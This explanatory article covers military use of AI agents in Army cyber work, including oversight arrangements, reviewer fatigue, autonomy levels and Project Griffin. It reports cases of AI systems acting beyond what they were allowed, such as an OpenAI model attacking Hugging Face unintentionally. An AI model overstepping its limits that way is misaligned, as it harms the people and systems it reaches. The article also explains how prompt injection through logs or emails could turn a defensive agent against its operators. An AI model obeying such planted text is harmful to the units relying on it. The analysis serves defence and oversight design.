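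Suppose an agent marks a server as fixed because someone emailed that it was. A sergeant accepts the entry, a supervisor approves the list, and the corps lets the server keep running. Then an intruder gets in through the unfixed flaw. The sergeant would have to answer for accepting an entry without evidence, and the commander for adopting a process that allowed it. The authorizing official decided to keep the server running, but relied on a false report. The rules don't cover how to divide the blame, so much of it could fall on the sergeant. That would be unfair if the unit had allowed only 36 seconds to check each entry, as in the invented 100-hour task.

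Stricter rules apply if an agent writes code. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on September 8. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that developers "remain fully accountable" for code they generate with AI, and that a human must approve AI changes to functions critical to security or safety. These rules would cover a small program that an agent wrote to match serial numbers, but not the list of flaws that the program helped produce.

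The U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management* (2025) requires system owners to capture prompts and outputs, decide which count as official records, and keep those in a traceable, auditable form. Some of these records may be open to requests under the Freedom of Information Act. If the Fort Campbell team followed this memo, the Army may already have time-stamped records of the agent's runs. Those would help test the 15-hour figure, but they wouldn't show how long people spent checking the output or how long the old method took.

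### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, decides task by task what its agents may do. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten civilians and service members, to handle all its AI work. That work ranges from helping with situation reports to building agents that hunt for intruders on the Pentagon's network, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). The task force created and trained its first agents in about 45 days.

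Each agent has a named job, such as data engineer or host analyst (who examines individual computers for signs of an intruder), and a job qualification record, as a soldier would. AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the command's head, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said in August that an agent trains for its job and goes on a mission with a human watching. When it makes a mistake, he said, people teach it the right way and it "retrains itself." By then the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" at work, as well as a red team of agents that plays the attacker to test defences.

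The command hasn't explained what this retraining involves. It may mean changing the model itself or only adding a line to its instructions. An added line is easy to inspect and remove. Changing the model can alter how it does other tasks, so testers would need to rerun the old tests.

Giving agents narrow jobs is a sensible way to limit them, but a test meant for soldiers is weaker evidence of ability when an agent passes it. A soldier who can trace an intruder in an exercise will usually notice when a real case looks different, while an agent may do perfectly in the exercise and then misread a log in an unfamiliar format. If the command runs many copies of the agent, they will all tend to make the same mistake.

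By October the task force had mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, including network analysts and analytic support staff. The agents start in a sandbox, a test area cut off from real systems, and people check and retrain them before letting them into the Army's network. Eubank said that none had "strayed" so far and that the command would reduce the guardrails gradually, DefenseScoop reported. The number of team roles that agents had filled on the live network is not public.

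In August, Eubank said that humans were responsible for all risk. In October he said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop," meaning that people supervise it. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) adds that every team of agents checked in with its human team daily. A governance board decides whether an agent may go on to do a task unsupervised.

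The arrangement hadn't changed between August and October, but the command was openly preparing to relax it. Eubank had hinted at this in the spring, when he told reporters that if AI only augments people, "we're going to be more behind than we believe," according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*.

Eubank also said in October that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Six months is about 1,040 working hours, so even if the agent ran around the clock, it cut the time by 95 percent. He didn't identify the task or say whether the two days included checking. With daily check-ins, people would have looked at the agent's work only once or twice before it finished, while the officer's supervisor would have had about 130 working days to notice something odd. An agent this fast needs check-ins after a set amount of work,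 such as every hundred records, as well as every day.

The command has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their running costs. GenAI.mil is built around such models, and its users don't have a dedicated task force watching each agent. Lexington's record so far is therefore limited evidence of how safe GenAI.mil's agents are.

### Confident errors and inattentive reviewers

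A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Semper Admin's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a guide for Marines, warns that the portal's tools can invent references, miscount and misquote. The Pentagon hasn't published how often they make these errors. The closest published rates are for the legal research tools tested in 2024, and today's models are much better.

Small error rates add up in an agent because each step relies on the one before. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake about 82 percent of the time. The usual safeguards are to require evidence for every entry and to have ordinary software check whatever it can, such as totals and serial numbers.

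The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a playbook for the Pentagon's software teams, recommends another safeguard: a "validator," a separate agent that checks the work before a person sees it. A validator is good at catching mechanical faults, such as a password left in a test file. But like the contracting brigade's review agent, it isn't an independent check if it uses the same model as the agent it checks.

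The remaining check is the human reviewer, whose job gets harder as the agent improves. Someone who has found nothing wrong in 500 entries will probably read the next one less carefully. The playbook warns that people under time pressure may approve work without evaluating it, and that review becomes "compliance theater" if they can't keep up with the volume. It also cites a 2025 survey of software development by DORA, a research programme, which linked the quality of AI-assisted work to how teams designed their oversight, not to how much AI they used. This is a correlation, and it doesn't show how many errors a typical reviewer misses.

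A unit could measure how well its reviewers catch an agent's errors by planting false entries. Suppose someone secretly puts 20 into a list of 600 and the reviewer finds 12, or 60 percent. If the agent made ten errors of its own that were about as hard to spot, the reviewer would miss roughly four. The test adds to the review time, and the unit has to remove the planted errors afterwards. The 179th Cyber Protection Team's soldiers reviewed every AI output in their exercise, and a test like this would have shown how well they caught errors.

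### Hidden instructions and excess access

In prompt injection, someone places text in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows it as an instruction. This can happen because a model receives its instructions and the documents as one stream of text. Builders can label the instructions and the documents, and developers train models to follow the labels, but nothing guarantees that a model will.

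The Mack Institute points out that the confusion can also arise without an attacker. Standard operating procedures are full of directives, so an agent summarizing one that includes the line "send the completed list to the brigade" might try to send a list. Cyber work carries extra risk because outsiders write some of what the agent reads. For example, a log may record the name of a file that an intruder created, and a suspicious email comes from someone the unit doesn't trust.

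The Mack Institute gives no success rates for such attacks, and the Pentagon hasn't published any for its own agents. Even a low rate would leave a risk, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1 percent chance of working, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Filters that look for suspicious text lower the rate, but the more dependable safeguard is to limit what the agent can do after it reads outside material, for instance by requiring a person to approve any message it sends.

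The risk of prompt injection is one reason to give an agent as little access as possible. An agent with all of an administrator's rights could change settings across the network, even if its task only requires reading one folder. A separate, read-only account would be enough for most drafting work. A successful injection could then still corrupt the draft, but it couldn't delete anything.

Restricting an agent's access also protects against an agent that goes wrong by itself. DefenseScoop reported in August that an OpenAI model had attacked the machine-learning company Hugging Face this year without anyone intending it to, and that an Army official called the incident a "reality check."

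Limiting the data the agent receives is harder. The playbook tells software teams not to expose controlled unclassified information, or details such as machine names and network addresses, to AI systems. However, GenAI.mil is approved for controlled unclassified information, and an agent that reviews vulnerability scans has to distinguish between machines. Ordinary software could replace each machine name with a code before the model processes the list, then restore the names. This would protect the names, but the unit would have to maintain the extra software.

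### Agents without an owner

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office, or CDAO (2026), said in June that staff had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the portal's first six months. An agent that nobody opens after its builder changes posts is mostly harmless, but one that runs on a schedule could keep sending a weekly summary based on a cancelled regulation.

The Army's low-code guidance requires an application owner, and its 2024 memo tells commands to account for their AI tools in the Army's central list of technology investments. An entry in that list makes sense for a large system but would be a lot of paperwork for an agent that tidies meeting notes. A lighter rule would be to give every shared agent an expiry date, when it would stop unless a named owner had rerun a few old cases and renewed it. Some useful agents would stop by accident, which is annoying but much easier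 to notice than a wrong answer.

### Drafting a document and acting on a network

The playbook defines six levels of autonomy, which a team sets separately for each task.

| Level | What the agent may do |
|---:|---|
| 0 | Give advice only |
| 1 | Draft text, code or plans that a person then applies |
| 2 | Propose exact changes, with a plan for testing them |
| 3 | Run commands inside a closed-off area with set limits |
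| 4 | Submit finished changes that only a person can accept |
| 5 | Put changes into use by itself |

Teams working with anything more sensitive than the lowest category of data should start at Level 0 or 1, and the Department of War doesn't recommend Level 5 for most settings. The levels are for software development, but they also fit staff work. An agent that drafts a plan for fixing flaws is at Level 1, while one that disconnects a suspicious machine from the network without asking is close to Level 5.

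A mistake in a draft does no harm until someone acts on it. If the agent lists the wrong server for disconnection, a sergeant who knows the network can cross it out. If the agent can disconnect servers without approval, the same mistake may stop fuel deliveries before anyone has read the agent's explanation. Spending an extra hour checking a draft usually only delays the work, but during an intrusion, the attacker can use that hour to reach more machines. This is a reason to let some agents act before a person checks their decisions, but it applies to only a small part of a division's cyber work.

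If the Fort Campbell agent only drafts documents, most of these dangers are unlikely, and the main risk is that someone approves a document with errors. If it can change network settings, the unit would need much stronger controls than a final read-through.

### Project Griffin

Project Griffin, the Army's plan for defensive cyber agents, grew out of an April exercise at the Pentagon in which 14 companies worked through a crisis with constant cyberattacks. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said his office found about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, of which Griffin was the first, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. Griffin's agents would respond to attacks together with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously." Pugh acknowledged that full autonomy raises policy and legal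 questions.

The agents would act through existing security tools, such as Microsoft Defender. In its request to industry, the Army asked for "confidence thresholds," which administrators can adjust to control how strongly the system responds. It also wanted a record of every action, a way to undo commands, and a master switch to stop pending actions within seconds.

The thresholds matter because real attacks are rare. Suppose an agent judges a million events a day, ten of which come from an intruder. If it catches all ten and wrongly flags one harmless event in 1,000, it will raise about 1,010 alarms, and only about one in 100 will be right. Acting on all of them could do the Army more harm than most intruders could. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but may miss a careful intruder. The undo function would help reverse mistakes, but not the disruption they had already caused, such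 as a flight crew going 20 minutes without its fuel schedule.

Officials also worry that an enemy could attack the agents themselves. Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber tools, said that vulnerable agents on the network would leave the Army worse off, DefenseScoop reported. A defensive agent must read hostile material and be able to change the network, so a successful prompt injection could turn it against the Army. In April, Eubank said the Army was at a "very nascent stage" of working out how to defend the AI it uses.

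Sok's other concern was cost. Companies typically charge for models by the token, a word or part of a word, and an agent that works in a loop may send the model much of the same text again at each step. Work on a monthly report ends, but network sensors produce data continuously. Sok told companies that the Army would have a problem with a pilot that looked great and then came with "an inflated cost at the end." Using cheap conventional software to discard routine events first would help, as long as it didn't also discard events caused by an intruder.

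The Army received more than 100 bids and announced in late October that it had picked Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology services company. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) puts the pilot's combined value at $2.6 million, a small sum for a network of the Army's size. World Wide Technology is working with the company Crogl to connect agents to the tools that cyber teams already use. The Army has published no results yet.

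Army Cyber Command is also planning agents for attack. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, describes documents about ECHOTRIBBLE, a programme for agents that would move through an adversary's systems on their own and "neutralize" targets. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a halt to AI development, told Biddle that this was "incredibly dangerous," because AI systems had already attacked targets nobody intended. Griffin's undo function would be much harder to reproduce for these agents, since the Army doesn't control the computers they would be changing.

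### Training the people who check

In November, Pentagon official Mark Gorak said that all the department's cybersecurity jobs would now have AI "as a fundamental requirement in training." *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he also described a shortage of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000. If that total includes the empty posts, the people in place would each have to do about 11 percent more work to fill the gap. Saving each of them 10 percent of their hours, roughly what the five soldiers in the earlier example gained, would be just enough. In practice, the tasks that suit an agent won't exactly match the work of the empty posts.

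Army Cyber Command expects agents to improve the remaining jobs. In its June article on Gabriel Nimbus, Garrett wrote that AI "advances the cyber profession itself" because soldiers spend less time sifting data and more time hunting and making decisions. This is plausible for an analyst with ten years' experience, who has seen enough logs to recognize an unusual one.

Sifting through data is dull, but it is how new analysts learn what normal traffic looks like, which machines always cause trouble and which records are usually wrong. A reviewer needs this knowledge to notice that an agent has left out a server. If agents do all the sifting, the Army could have good reviewers now and far fewer in ten years, when today's sergeants have left. But a junior analyst with a good agent may see many more cases in a year, and can ask it to explain each one. Neither side of this debate has published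 evidence from Army units, so it is hard to know which effect is larger.

Gorak said candidates taking the Pentagon's new hiring tests will do real tasks in a cyber range, a simulated network for practice, under a time limit so strict that they will need AI to finish. That is a fair test of how well someone works with AI, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether they can tell when the AI is wrong unless the examiners also plant errors or have candidates do one task without AI.

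If junior soldiers regularly did a random tenth of a job by hand before seeing the agent's version, the unit could check the agent's accuracy and also protect these skills. On a 100-hour task, this would reduce the saving from 85 hours to about 75.
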